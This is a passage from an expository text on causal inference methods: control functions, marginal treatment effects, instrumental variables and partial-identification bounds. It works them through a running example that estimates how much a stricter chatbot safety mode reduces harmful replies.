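Among users of the same rank, only the flag determines who has the mode, so exposure is unrelated to unobserved risk and $U$ is a control variable. The analyst has to recover $U$ from the log. This is often possible when exposure comes in degrees, as the next section explains, but an on/off exposure shows only which side of the cutoff a user is on.

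| Rollout flag | Has the mode | Harm rate | Range of $U$ | Ordinary residual | Generalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | yes | 90 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| Off | no | 40 | 0.2 to 1 | −0.2 | −0.35 |
| On | yes | 50 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| On | no | 20 | 0.6 to 1 | −0.6 | −0.97 |

A user who lacks the mode while the flag is off could be anywhere in the last 80% of the queue. *Set-Valued Control Functions* (Han and Kaido, 2024) treats such an interval as the control function and derives the range of effects consistent with it, instead of a single estimate.

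We could not determine the average effect from the log even if it recorded every user's exact rank, because it contains users of the same rank with and without the mode only between ranks 0.2 and 0.6. Everyone at rank 0.1 has the mode and nobody at rank 0.9 does, whatever the flag's setting.

### The generalized residual

The traditional way to get a single number out of the interval is to assume a distribution. Let $V=\Phi^{-1}(U)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so that $V$ is the rank on a normal scale. A user has the mode if $V\le c$, with $c=\Phi^{-1}(p(Z))$. The analyst cannot observe $V$ but can calculate its average on each side of the cutoff. The normal density $\phi$ satisfies $\phi'(v)=-v\,\phi(v)$, so the integral of $v\,\phi(v)$ up to $c$ is $-\phi(c)$, and therefore

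$$E[V\mid D=1,Z]=-\frac{\phi(c)}{p(Z)},\qquad E[V\mid D=0,Z]=\frac{\phi(c)}{1-p(Z)}$$

Reversing the sign, so that users near the front of the queue get high values, and combining the two cases gives the *generalized residual*:

$$r=D\,\frac{\phi(c)}{p(Z)}-(1-D)\,\frac{\phi(c)}{1-p(Z)}=\frac{\phi(c)}{p(Z)\,(1-p(Z))}\,\big(D-p(Z)\big)$$

This is the ordinary residual $D-p(Z)$ times a factor that depends on the flag. In the example, the factor is 1.75 with the flag off and 1.61 with it on. Software such as Stata's *cfprobit* command can fit a probit model of exposure and add its generalized residual to a probit model of a yes-or-no outcome.

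The simplest use of $r$ is to regress harm on exposure and $r$, with one coefficient for each. In the example this gives an effect of −31.4, which is neither the complier effect of −30 nor the average effect of −25.6. Kline and Walters trace this version to a 1986 study by the economist Robert LaLonde and explain why it generally doesn't match the complier effect. Using one coefficient on $r$ assumes that unobserved risk raises harm by the same amount with and without the mode, so the mode must help everyone equally. The estimate would match the complier effect if the two exposure rates added up to one, as 0.2 and 0.8 do, because the factor would then be the same for both values of the flag. Otherwise the regression generally can't fit all four harm rates with its three coefficients.

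### Straight selection curves

The remedy is to let unobserved risk affect harm differently with and without the mode. Let $m_1(u)$ be the average harm rate that users of rank $u$ would have with the mode, and $m_0(u)$ the rate they would have without it. The difference between these curves is the *marginal treatment effect*, the average effect among users of rank $u$:

$$\mathrm{MTE}(u)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid U=u]=m_1(u)-m_0(u)$$

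Anders Björklund and Robert Moffitt introduced the idea in 1987, and James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil later generalized it. Its attraction is that the effects companies ask about are all averages of this one curve:

$$\text{complier effect}=\frac{1}{p(1)-p(0)}\int_{p(0)}^{p(1)}\mathrm{MTE}(u)\,du,\qquad \text{average effect}=\int_0^1\mathrm{MTE}(u)\,du$$

An older method, local instrumental variables, estimates the curve from how the overall harm rate changes with the share of users exposed. An on/off flag gives only two points, a harm rate of 50 at 20% exposure and 38 at 60%, which can determine a constant effect but not a sloping one. *Beyond LATE with a discrete instrument* (Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall, 2012) analyzes exposed and unexposed users separately, so the same flag gives four harm rates, enough to determine two straight lines.

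Exposed users have an average rank of 0.1 with the flag off and 0.3 with it on. For unexposed users, the average ranks are 0.6 and 0.8. If $m_1(u)=a_1+b_1u$ and $m_0(u)=a_0+b_0u$, the harm rates in the table require

$$a_1+0.1\,b_1=90,\quad a_1+0.3\,b_1=50,\qquad a_0+0.6\,b_0=40,\quad a_0+0.8\,b_0=20$$

The solution is $m_1(u)=110-200u$ and $m_0(u)=100-100u$, so the marginal treatment effect is $10-100u$. Compliers have an average rank of 0.4, so their average effect is −30, as before. The whole population has an average rank of 0.5, so its average effect is −40.

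If the errors are normal, the analyst fits lines in $V$ instead of $u$, which is equivalent to giving the generalized residual separate coefficients for exposed and unexposed users. The same four harm rates give $m_1=15.9-52.9V$ and $m_0=51.4-32.5V$. Since $V$ averages zero, the average effect is $15.9-51.4$, or about −35.4. The complier effect is again −30.

### Why the curves agree on compliers

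Kline and Walters prove that this agreement is exact for a wide family of control functions. Each member of the family assumes

$$m_d(u)=\alpha_d+\gamma_d\,\big(J(u)-\mu_J\big),\qquad d=0,1$$

where $J$ is any continuous, strictly increasing function and $\mu_J$ is its average. Choosing $J(u)=u$ gives the straight lines, and $J(u)=\Phi^{-1}(u)$ gives the normal model, which economists call the "Heckit" after Heckman. Whatever the choice of $J$, the estimated complier effect equals the instrumental variables estimate to the last digit.

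The shape of the curve does not affect the estimated complier effect, because each curve has two free coefficients and is fitted to two harm rates, so it matches them exactly. The effect then follows from arithmetic. When the flag is on, a third of exposed users are always-takers with a harm rate of 90 and two-thirds are compliers. The group averages 50, so the compliers must have a rate of 30. When the flag is off, half of unexposed users are never-takers with a rate of 20 and half are compliers. This group averages 40, so the compliers must have a rate of 60. The complier effect is therefore 30 − 60 = −30.

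The theorem requires that the flag raise exposure in the sample and that the sample contain at least one user in each of the four combinations of flag and exposure. The second condition fails for a new safeguard that nobody has without the flag. Every exposed user is then a complier, so the log gives only one harm rate with the safeguard, which is not enough to determine a line. The instrumental variables estimate still works in that case, and it equals the effect on everyone who got the safeguard.

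Maximum likelihood, which estimates exposure and harm together in one step, can give a different complier effect from the instrumental variables method. For a yes-or-no outcome and a model with just enough parameters, Kline and Walters show that the two effects match if and only if the instrumental variables estimates of compliers' rates are between 0% and 100%. The effects would differ in the flu vaccine experiment that Imbens reanalyzed, where the estimated rate for vaccinated compliers was below zero.

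### Why they disagree about everyone else

Each curve must extrapolate to the two harm rates missing from the log: the rate for flagged accounts without the mode and the rate for old apps with it. The table adds an exponential curve, $m_d(u)=A_de^{-k_du}$, which also reproduces all four harm rates and the complier effect.

| Curve | Flagged accounts without the mode | Old apps with the mode | Average effect |
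|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90 | −50 | −40.0 |
| Normal | 97 | −35 | −35.4 |
| Exponential | 132 | 6 | −25.8 |
| Truth | 150 | 16 | −25.6 |

Harm rates cannot be negative, so the linear and normal curves are both wrong in this example. The linear curve implies that the mode would prevent 70 harms per 100,000 messages on old apps, which have only 20 to prevent, and none on flagged accounts, where it actually prevents the most. A company that relied on this curve would rush to update old apps and might switch the mode off for flagged accounts.

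The exponential curve rules out negative rates, and its estimate is within 0.3 of the true average effect, but only by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. It estimates an effect of −42 for flagged accounts instead of −60, and −14 for old apps instead of −4. An analyst with only the log would have no reason to prefer it to another curve that stays positive.

When the exposure and the flag are both on/off, the control function adds no information about compliers beyond what instrumental variables provide. It also extrapolates to everyone else, but that extrapolation depends on the chosen functional form. Kline and Walters similarly conclude that in simple cases like this one, the two methods give different answers because of disagreement about whose effect to estimate.

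Brinch and colleagues also propose a test of whether the complier effect applies to everyone. When the flag comes on, the average harm rate falls by 40 among exposed users, from 90 to 50, and by 20 among unexposed users, from 40 to 20. If both curves are straight, unequal changes mean that the effect varies with rank. The effect does vary here, but the fitted line has the wrong slope, so the mode appears more effective toward the back of the queue when it is most effective at the front. The test compares how fast harm falls along the with-mode curve at the front and along the without-mode curve at the back, so a bend in the curves can look like a difference in effects. If the mode lowered every group's harm rate by 10, the average would fall from 140 to 80 among exposed users and from 40 to 20 among unexposed users, and the test would wrongly indicate that the effect varies.

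In their own application, Brinch and colleagues compared estimates from two instruments. They estimated how having at least two siblings instead of one affects the schooling of first-born children, using records on 514,049 Norwegians. One instrument was whether the two oldest children were of the same sex, which makes parents more likely to have a third, and the other was a twin birth. The estimated effect was 0.165 years of schooling with the first instrument and 0.051 with the second. The linear test rejected a constant effect, and a more flexible curve suggested that the effect is positive for some families and negative for others. One would expect the two estimates to differ if the instruments change family size for different families.

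### Bounds on the average effect

An analyst who does not trust any particular curve can calculate the range of average effects that plausible curves could produce. *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters* (Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky, 2018) provides a general method. The harm rates in the log and the effect of interest are all weighted averages of $m_0$ and $m_1$. The method finds the smallest and largest effects among all pairs of curves that match the log and satisfy the analyst's assumptions. For many assumptions this is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

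In the running example, the search is simple enough to do by hand. Only six numbers matter, the harm rates of the three groups with and without the mode, and the log determines four of them. Let $x$ be the unknown rate of flagged accounts without the mode and $y$ that of old apps with it. Then

$$\text{average effect}=0.2\,(90-x)+0.4\,(-30)+0.4\,(y-20)=-2-0.2x+0.4y$$

If $x$ and $y$ can be anything from 0 to 100,000, this gives the uselessly wide bounds of about −20,000 and +40,000 from the first section. Suppose instead that the mode never increases harm, so $x$ is at least 90 and $y$ is at most 20. Suppose also that flagged accounts would have at most 200 harms per 100,000 messages without the mode, so $x$ is at most 200. The average effect then lies between $-2-40+0=-42$ and $-2-18+8=-12$.

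The upper end of −12 is the average effect if the mode helps only compliers, so it does not depend on the cap of 200. The lower end falls by 10 for every 50 added to the cap. The platform might base the cap on the same accounts' harm rate before the mode existed, with a margin for changes since then. It could instead assume that the mode reduces no group's harm rate by more than half, the reduction it produces for compliers. Then $x$ is at most 180 and $y$ is at least 10, and the bounds become −34 and −12.

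An estimate can fall within the bounds even if the curve behind it is wrong. The linear and normal estimates, −40 and −35.4, both lie between −42 and −12, although each relies on an impossible harm rate for old apps. The bounds also rest on assumptions that need defending, including that the mode never increases harm. That assumption would fail if refusals drove some users to more dangerous requests that the mode handled badly.

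Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an invented yes-or-no outcome and an instrument that exposes 35%, 60% or 70% of people. They extrapolate to everyone with a rank between 0.35 and 0.9, for whom the true effect is 4.6 percentage points. Without assumptions about the shape of the curves, the bounds on this effect are −13.8 and +40.7 points. Requiring both curves to fall with rank narrows the bounds to −9.5 and +7.7, and also requiring the curves to be smooth polynomials narrows them to 0 and +6.7.

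Asking a narrower question also tightens the bounds. Suppose the company wants to know only what it would gain by bringing the mode to a random half of old apps. The users of those apps send 20% of messages and have 20 harms per 100,000. If the mode never increases harm, the change would lower the platform's overall harm rate by between 0 and 4 per 100,000. These bounds require no assumption about flagged accounts.

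Exact bounds are harder to write down when the outcome has several levels, as a severity score does. *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) proves that the number of terms in these bounds grows exponentially with the number of levels, and supplies code to compute the bounds for on/off instruments.

### What further waves and covariates add

More waves help only if they produce new exposure rates. If every wave raises exposure from 20% to 60%, ten waves give the same four harm rates as one wave, but measured more precisely. Brinch and colleagues show that $N$ different exposure rates can determine polynomial curves of degree $N-1$, so three rates can determine a quadratic.

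Suppose the platform gives a third random group both the flag and a patch that brings the mode to half of the old apps. Exposure rises from 60% to 80%, and the harm rate falls from 38 to 37.2. The effect on the newly exposed users is $-0.8/0.2=-4$. The linear curve, fitted without this group, predicted −60 for them, and even the exponential curve predicted −17. The best use of an extra exposure rate is to test the extrapolation in this way, on users of a kind that was never exposed in the data used to fit the curve.

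Refitting with quadratic curves to include the new group changes the estimated average effect to −19.3. This is closer to −25.6 than the linear estimate was, but is now too small in magnitude. The bounds narrow only slightly, from −42 and −12 to −38.8 and −12.8, because most of their width comes from flagged accounts. Narrowing them much further would require taking the mode away from some of those accounts, which a safety team would have good reason to refuse.

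With several exposure rates, an analyst may also choose a simpler curve than the data allow. This makes the estimates more precise, but the curve may not match every harm rate. Kline and Walters recommend reporting the model's implied complier effects next to the instrumental variables estimates. If a simple curve reproduces several of those estimates, there is more reason to trust its extrapolations.

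Covariates, the recorded characteristics of users, can supply further exposure rates. Suppose the flag raises exposure from 10% to 40% in one country and from 50% to 80% in another. An analyst can join the two pieces into one longer curve by assuming *additive separability*: a user's country may raise or lower the curves but not change their shape. Under this assumption, an on/off instrument and $M$ covariate values can determine curves of degree $M$. The assumption is doubtful for harm, because if one country has twice the harm rate of another at every rank, its curve is also twice as steep.

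Ren (2026), in *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs*, derives the bias that results when separability fails and finds that it can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. The bias disappears if the effect varies with rank in the same way in every group, or if exposure does not depend on the covariate. In the second case, however, the method gains no extra exposure rates, because they come from that dependence. Ren advises estimating the curves separately for each covariate value, which avoids the separability assumption but again leaves few exposure rates for each curve.

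Complier effects may also differ between countries only because the compliers have different ranks. In the example above, their ranks run from 0.1 to 0.4 in one country and from 0.5 to 0.8 in the other. *Informative Local Average Treatment Effects Using Propensity Scores* (Huber and Lee, 2026) keeps the range of ranks fixed by comparing only groups whose exposure rates match at each value of the instrument. The paper applies this method to Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people, and finds that training raised earnings at age 20. The estimates for younger participants are closer to zero, but they are too imprecise to settle how the effect changes with age.

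Their approach also gives a test with a single on/off instrument. If the effect depends neither on rank nor on any covariate left out of the comparison, users who share the covariate of interest should have the same complier effect at every pair of exposure rates. If they don't, the effect depends on rank, an omitted covariate, or both. Extending the complier effect to everyone requires that the effect not depend on rank. To conclude from a failed test that this assumption is false, the analyst needs a separate argument that the effect doesn't depend on the omitted covariates.

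### When monotonicity fails

The queue exists only if the instrument never moves two users in opposite directions. If a new router version catches some messages the old one missed but drops others it caught, the order of users can change, and one rank per user can't describe both versions. Kline and Walters construct a selection model with this kind of reordering that fits both exposure rates and all four harm rates exactly but gives a different complier effect from the instrumental variables method, so a good fit to the log is not evidence that the queue exists. Han and Kaido's bounds can handle reordering by giving each user a separate rank for each value of the instrument.

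When an instrument takes many values, some violations of monotonicity are harmless. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (Sigstad, 2024) studies judges who differ in strictness. To estimate the effect on defendants whom the strictest judge would punish but the most lenient would not, we need only assume that the strictest judge is never more lenient than the most lenient one in the same case. The other judges may disagree in any pattern. If a platform randomly assigns messages among several routers, the equivalent assumption is that the router that sends the most messages to the safer model would also send it every message that the router sending the fewest would.

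Sigstad also shows that an extrapolated average effect doesn't require monotonicity if the extrapolation is correct. The average effect is the platform's harm rate with everyone exposed minus its rate with nobody exposed. In the running example, these rates are 36.4 and 62, but the log only shows rates of 38 at 60% exposure and 50 at 20%. A straight line through those two points gives 26 at full exposure and 56 at zero exposure, both wrong. An instrument that exposed 5% of users at one setting and 95% at another would leave much less to extrapolate. But individual points on the marginal treatment effect curve have no clear meaning without monotonicity, so Sigstad recommends estimating the overall effects directly.

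### Extrapolating from a weak instrument

Extrapolation magnifies small errors, especially if the instrument barely changes exposure. Write $\bar Y_{dz}$ for the average harm rate of users with exposure $d$ and flag $z$. For linear curves, Ren's formula for the average effect is

$$\frac{p(1)\,(\bar Y_{10}-\bar Y_{00})-p(0)\,(\bar Y_{11}-\bar Y_{01})+\bar Y_{11}-\bar Y_{10}}{p(1)-p(0)}=\frac{0.6(50)-0.2(30)-40}{0.4}=-40$$

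If the measured harm rate of exposed users with the flag on is too high by 1, this estimate rises by $(1-p(0))/(p(1)-p(0))=2$. For the prompt that raised use of an optional strict mode from 10% to 18%, the same error would raise the estimate by about 11. When harm is rare, errors of this size are hard to avoid even in large logs (see the section on standard errors).

Analysts usually check an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, which tests whether the instrument changes exposure at all. Ren shows that this can mislead when the curves are not straight lines. Suppose four waves have exposure rates of 20%, 21%, 59% and 60%. The F-statistic may be very large because 20% and 60% are far apart, but estimating a cubic curve requires four clearly different rates, and these waves provide little more than two. In Ren's simulations of a quadratic model with too few distinct rates, a standard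 test at the 5% level rejected the true value 14% of the time.

Ren's alternative for linear curves avoids dividing by the change in exposure. For each candidate value of the average effect, the analyst multiplies the value by $p(1)-p(0)$ and tests whether the result differs from the numerator by more than chance would explain. The confidence set contains every value that passes. It keeps its stated coverage however weak the instrument is, though a weak instrument makes it wide. Ren also develops a version for more flexible curves and applies it to data on whether declining to prosecute minor offenses reduces reoffending. With higher-degree curves, this version and the standard method led to substantially different conclusions. Neither method corrects for a wrong curve. In the running example, a larger log would only make the estimate of −40 more precise.

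## Estimating the effect when exposure comes in degrees

When exposure is on or off, the log shows only which side of a cutoff a user is on, so the analyst can't recover the user's exact rank in the queue. Exposure can also come in degrees, for example when a stricter chatbot mode works on only some of a user's devices. Let $X$ be the share of a user's messages in a month that the mode covers. If $X$ varies smoothly across users, the analyst can calculate each user's rank and compare users who have the same rank but different exposure.

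### A user's rank as a control variable

The control variable comes from Imbens and Newey (2009), in *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity*:

$$V=F(X\mid Z)$$

Here $F(x\mid z)$ is the share of users in rollout wave $z$ whose exposure is at most $x$. To compute $V$ for each user, the analyst finds the fraction of the wave whose exposure is at or below that user's. A user with $V=0.25$ has more exposure than about a quarter of the wave. A low $V$ means low exposure, whereas the queue in the previous section began with the users who get the mode most readily.

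To see when $V$ works, we model exposure as $X=h(Z,\eta)$ and harm as $Y=g(X,\varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ stands for the unrecorded reasons for a user's exposure and $\varepsilon$ for all causes of harm other than exposure. The exclusion condition is that the wave $Z$ does not appear in $g$. Imbens and Newey also require that $\eta$ be a single number, that exposure rise strictly with $\eta$ in every wave, and that $Z$ be independent of the pair $(\eta,\varepsilon)$.

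Under these conditions, sorting the users in a wave by exposure also sorts them by $\eta$. Every wave has the same distribution of $\eta$, so users of rank 0.25 have the same $\eta$ whichever wave they are in. Their exposure differs only because their waves differ, and the wave is unrelated to $\varepsilon$. $\varepsilon$ can contain any number of causes, so the mode can affect users of the same rank very differently.

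A randomly assigned flag satisfies the independence condition. If the platform instead puts riskier users in the first wave, users with a rank of 0.25 in that wave are different kinds of people from users with the same rank in later waves, and comparing them no longer isolates the effect of exposure.

### An example with two ranks

In the running example, every user has the mode on either all messages or none. Suppose instead that people use a mixture of devices, and that turning on the flag for a random half of users makes the mode available on more of their devices.

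| Rank | Exposure, flag off | Exposure, flag on | Harm rate, flag off | Harm rate, flag on | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 48 | 39 | −30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 70 | 60 | −50 |

The slope is the change in harm divided by the change in exposure. At rank 0.25 it is $(39-48)/(0.5-0.2)=-30$. If harm changes linearly with exposure, these users would have 30 fewer harms per 100,000 messages with the mode on for every message than with it on for none.

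Comparing users of different ranks gives the opposite sign. With the flag off, users with an exposure of 0.6 have 22 more harms per 100,000 messages than users with an exposure of 0.2, because the more exposed users are riskier to begin with.

If the level of harm and the slope both change evenly with rank, a regression on exposure, rank and their product fits all four harm rates:

$$\hat Y=77-40X+92\,(V-\tfrac12)-40X\,(V-\tfrac12)$$

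Ranks average one half, so the average effect of going from no exposure to full exposure is −40. If the two ranks stand for the lower and upper halves of users, the flag lowers average harm by 9.5 and raises average exposure by 0.25, so ordinary instrumental variables would give the ratio of the two, −38. This estimate gives more weight to the lower half because the flag raises their exposure by 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the upper half.

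When exposure $X$ is the share of a user's messages that the mode covers, a linear effect is a reasonable first guess. If the mode changes only the replies it covers, and the covered messages are as risky as the user's other messages, then the user's harm rate is a weighted average of two fixed rates, one with the mode and one without, and is therefore linear in $X$. The effect is no longer linear if users change their behavior in response to the mode. Some may move their risky requests to a device without the mode, so partial exposure reduces harm very little. Others may stop making risky requests on all their devices after one refusal, in which case most of the reduction comes from the first few covered messages.

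### When users change places

Anyone can compute $V$ from a log, and it will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every wave. *Identification of Treatment Effects Using Control Functions* (Florens, Heckman and colleagues, 2008) points out that this is not enough to make $V$ a valid control variable. Users also have to stay in the same order in every wave.

A rollout can change the order of users' exposure. Suppose the mode already works in the newest phone app and the flag adds it to the website. One user sends 20% of messages from the phone app and 70% from the website, and another sends 30% and 10%. Both send the rest from old apps. The flag raises the first user's exposure from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second user's from 0.3 to 0.4, which reverses their order. Exposure depends on two separate habits, phone app use and website use, and a single rank can't represent both.

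The same problem arises when people choose their exposure according to how it affects them. Florens and colleagues give the example of choosing how long to stay in school. One number can describe selection if people differ only in how much each extra year raises their wages and in what it costs them, but not if they also differ in how quickly the benefit of extra years declines. In that case, the rank doesn't fully control for selection. Chatbot users may choose in a similar way, since they have more reason to switch devices the more often the mode blocks their requests. The problem disappears if people choose without knowing how the treatment will affect them.

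*Identification in Triangular Systems Using Control Functions* (Kasy, 2011) shows that valid control functions exist only when the number of unobserved factors driving exposure is limited, a restriction Kasy considers hard to justify in most applications. *Instrumental Variables with Unrestricted Heterogeneity and Continuous Treatment* (Kasy, 2014) shows that averaging over $V$ still gives the right average outcome at each exposure level when several unobserved factors drive exposure. But this requires a continuous instrument that raises everyone's exposure and varies widely, and the estimates for individual ranks can no longer be interpreted.

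The rank method does not need the monotonicity condition from the first section. The flag may raise some users' exposure and lower others', as long as their order stays the same. Suppose a new setting raises exposure from 0.2 to 0.4 at rank 0.25 and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 at rank 0.75. Average exposure stays at 0.5, so the instrumental variables ratio would divide by zero, but the rank method can still use the difference of 0.2 at each rank. Cherodian and Tchuente (2026) study instruments of this kind in *Distributional Instruments*, with an application to Medicare Part D, a US program that insures older people against high drug costs. The program reduced the risk of very large bills, which can change the spread of people's spending much more than its average.

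### Why a flag cannot give full support

A company deciding how widely to apply the mode needs $\mu(x)$, the average harm rate if everyone had exposure $x$. With a valid control variable, the analyst can take the harm rate at exposure $x$ for each rank and average over ranks:

$$\mu(x)=\int_0^1E[Y\mid X=x,\,V=v]\,dv$$

This requires *full support*, meaning that users of every rank sometimes have exposure $x$. A flag cannot provide it, because it gives each rank only two exposures. In the example, an exposure of 0.5 occurs at rank 0.25 with the flag on. Suppose it also occurs at rank 0.625 with the flag off. Users of other ranks never have an exposure of exactly 0.5, so the log does not show what their harm rates would be at that exposure. Extra waves add a few more ranks at each exposure, but no finite number of waves can cover every rank.

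Kasy (2014) proves that if exposure is continuous and the instrument has finitely many values, the data are "completely uninformative" about the average outcome at any exposure unless we make further assumptions. Any curve within the outcome's possible range is consistent with the data. This holds even if the instrument raises everyone's exposure, because harm could still change abruptly between nearby exposures.

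Limiting how steeply harm can change would rule out such curves, but Kasy thinks this kind of limit is hard to justify in most cases. For a safeguard, the obvious limit is also too loose to help. If the mode covers another 1% of a user's messages and changes only those replies, the user's harm rate can change by at most 1,000 per 100,000 messages, which is many times larger than any harm rate in the example.

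A better solution is for the platform to draw each account's start time at random from the whole month, instead of rolling out in a few waves. Exposure over the month will then range from almost none to almost all for most kinds of user.

### Restricting how exposure enters

If the rollout has already happened, the analyst can assume a shape for the relationship instead. Newey and Stouli (2018), in *Heterogenous Coefficients, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Treatment Effects*, assume that

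$$E[Y\mid X,V]=p(X)'q(V)$$

where $p(X)$ is a list of known functions of exposure and $q(V)$ gives their coefficients, which may vary with rank in any way. For a straight line, $p(X)=(1,X)'$, so each rank has its own intercept and its own slope.

The data identify these coefficients if the second-moment matrix of $p(X)$ is nonsingular at almost every rank. For a straight line, this matrix is

$$E[p(X)p(X)'\mid V]=\begin{pmatrix}1&E[X\mid V]\\E[X\mid V]&E[X^2\mid V]\end{pmatrix}$$

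Its determinant is the variance of exposure among users of the same rank. In the example, this variance is 0.0225 at rank 0.25 and 0.01 at rank 0.75. Both are positive, so the log identifies both lines. Newey and Stouli prove that an instrument with two values is enough to identify a straight line if it changes exposure at almost every rank.

Two exposures are not enough to identify a curve. Adding $c\,(X-0.2)(X-0.5)$ to the line at rank 0.25 leaves the fit unchanged for any value of $c$, because the added term is zero at both exposures in the log. But the estimated effect of going from no exposure to full exposure becomes $-30+0.3c$, which could be any number.

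Newey and Stouli's general rule is that each rank needs at least as many distinct exposures as $p(X)$ has terms. Each distinct exposure contributes a matrix of rank one (in the linear algebra sense), and two such matrices can't sum to a nonsingular three-by-three matrix. Two exposures therefore identify a line, which has two terms, but not a quadratic, which has three. The abstract of the 2018 paper gives a stricter count, under which two exposures wouldn't identify even a line. *Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* (Newey and Stouli, 2025) states the rule correctly.

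Suppose the platform adds a third wave, in which users at rank 0.25 have an exposure of 0.7 and a harm rate of 37. The line predicts $39-30(0.2)=33$, so the relationship is curved. A quadratic through all three points has $c=40$, which changes the estimated effect of full exposure from −30 to −18.

The quadratic is not very credible either. It reaches its lowest point at an exposure of about 0.73 and then rises to 40 at full exposure. Both are extrapolations, because no user at this rank has an exposure above 0.7. With three terms and three points, the fit is always perfect, so it is not evidence for the quadratic. A fourth exposure could test the quadratic, just as the third tested the line. The 2025 paper derives all the testable restrictions that such models imply.

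The rule depends on the number of distinct exposures at each rank, not the number of waves. If exposure for users at rank 0.75 stays at 0.8 in the third wave, the log still contains only two distinct exposures for that rank. The analyst can then fit a quadratic for the lower rank but not for the upper one, and so cannot use quadratics to calculate the average effect over all users.

### Restricting how rank enters

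The alternative is to leave the effect of exposure unrestricted and assume a shape for how harm varies with rank. In the simplest case, harm at each exposure is a straight line in $V$. The data must then contain at least two ranks at each exposure, which a two-valued flag can supply.

At an exposure of 0.5, users with the flag on have rank 0.25 and a harm rate of 39. Suppose users with the flag off have rank 0.625 and a harm rate of 66. The line through these two points rises by 72 per unit of rank. Its value at the average rank of 0.5 is the estimate of $\mu(0.5)$, which is $39+72(0.25)=57$. The regression with rank-specific lines gives the same answer, $77-40(0.5)=57$, because harm in this example is linear in both exposure and rank.

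This approach allows the effect of exposure to have any shape, but only at exposures that occur in more than one wave. Very low exposures may occur only with the flag off, and very high ones only with it on. A company that wants to compare no exposure with full exposure would then lack the data to do so. The assumption about rank may also be wrong. If a few very risky users are concentrated at the top ranks, harm rises steeply there and a straight line fits badly.

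Researchers can also restrict both parts at once. Newey and Stouli (2019), in *Control Variables, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Structural Functions*, show that the matrix condition then has to hold over only part of the range of ranks or exposures. The estimate depends more heavily on the assumed shapes, because they fill in the rest of the range.

These results do not extend the rank method to on/off safeguards. *Heterogeneous Coefficients, Control Variables, and Identification of Multiple Treatment Effects* (Newey and Stouli, 2020) uses recorded characteristics of the users as the control variables for on/off treatments. The matrix condition then reduces to the overlap condition from the first section, which does not correct for causes that the log does not record.

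### A test with household budgets

Newey and Stouli's 2019 paper tests how much a coarse instrument reduces accuracy. The data are from a 1995 UK survey and cover 1,655 couples with at most two children. For food and leisure, the paper estimates *Engel curves*, which describe how the share of a household's budget spent on a good changes with total spending. The instrument for total spending is the gross earnings of the head of the household.

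Earnings are continuous, so the researchers could first estimate the curves with the full instrument. They then grouped earnings into 2, 3, 5 or 15 values and estimated the curves again, once with groups of equal size and once with bands of equal width.

The estimates barely changed in most cases. They differed most from the original curves with two bands of equal width, where the lower band held only 6% of households. A rollout that stops at its first small ramp would split users about as unevenly. If the flag were on for 6% of users instead of half, the variance of exposure at rank 0.25 would fall from 0.0225 to about 0.005.

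The test is more reassuring about coarse instruments than about the assumed shapes. The main model was linear in the logarithm of total spending with both the full and the coarse instruments, so all the estimates could share the same error. The researchers report similar results with more flexible curves. Household budgets are probably an easier case than harm, since every household spends something on food, while most users never receive a harmful reply.

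### Other ways to fill the gap

Florens and colleagues restrict the curves less than Newey and Stouli do. They leave the average curve free and assume only that each person's deviation from it is a polynomial in exposure. But they need exposure and rank to vary separately enough that no function of exposure equals a function of rank unless both are constant.

They give an example in which an instrument with two values fails this test. Scaled to shares of messages, exposure is $V/2$ with the flag off and $V/2+1/2$ with it on. An exposure of 0.3 can occur only at rank 0.6 with the flag off, and an exposure of 0.8 only at rank 0.6 with the flag on. Exposure alone determines the rank, so the analyst can't tell whether a bump in harm comes from the average curve or from riskier users at that rank. Newey and Stouli's straight lines would still work in this example because they rule out bumps in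 the average curve. Florens and colleagues prove that their method works with a suitable continuous instrument.

Alexander Torgovitsky (2015) and Xavier D'Haultfœuille and Philippe Février (2015) let the curve take any shape but allow only one unobserved cause of the outcome, just as the rank method allows only one unobserved reason for exposure. Two users with the same exposure and the same outcome must then respond identically to any change in exposure. The analyst can therefore link comparisons in a chain. For example, the flag may show the effect of raising exposure from 0.2 to 0.5 at one rank, while users whose exposure is already 0.5 with the flag off show the effect of raising it further.

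As Kasy notes, evidence from many fields contradicts the idea that people with the same outcome respond identically. The idea is especially doubtful for harm, because a user who asks many mildly risky questions and a user who asks one dangerous question can have the same harm rate but respond very differently to a stricter mode. When harm is also rare, almost every user's recorded rate is zero, and we can learn little from a zero about how risky the user is.

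Another option is to accept a range. When support is incomplete, Imbens and Newey compute bounds by filling in the missing ranks with the lowest and highest possible outcomes. With a flag, almost every rank is missing at any given exposure, so these bounds exclude nothing. Assumptions about the direction and bend of the curve narrow the range more. If more exposure never increases harm, and each equal increase prevents no more harm than the one before, the first two waves imply that raising exposure from 0.2 to 1 at rank 0.25 would prevent between 9 and 24 harms per 100,000 messages. Adding the third wave narrows this to between 11 and 14. The quadratic's estimate of 8 falls outside the range because its curve turns upward. But the second assumption would fail if users moved their risky requests to whichever devices still lacked the mode.

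Platforms also observe the same users month after month. *A Control Function Approach to Estimate Panel Data Binary Response Model* (Tiwari, 2021) uses such repeated observations to separate lasting differences between people from temporary ones, which allows for more than one unobserved reason for exposure. The method identifies average effects on a yes-or-no outcome even with a discrete instrument, if exposure varies widely enough. However, it assumes a linear equation for exposure with normally distributed errors, which is a poor fit when exposure is a share between 0 and 1.

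### Users at exactly 0 or 1

The rank method needs exposure to vary smoothly, but on a real platform many users would have an exposure of exactly 0 or 1, as with the old apps and flagged accounts in the running example.

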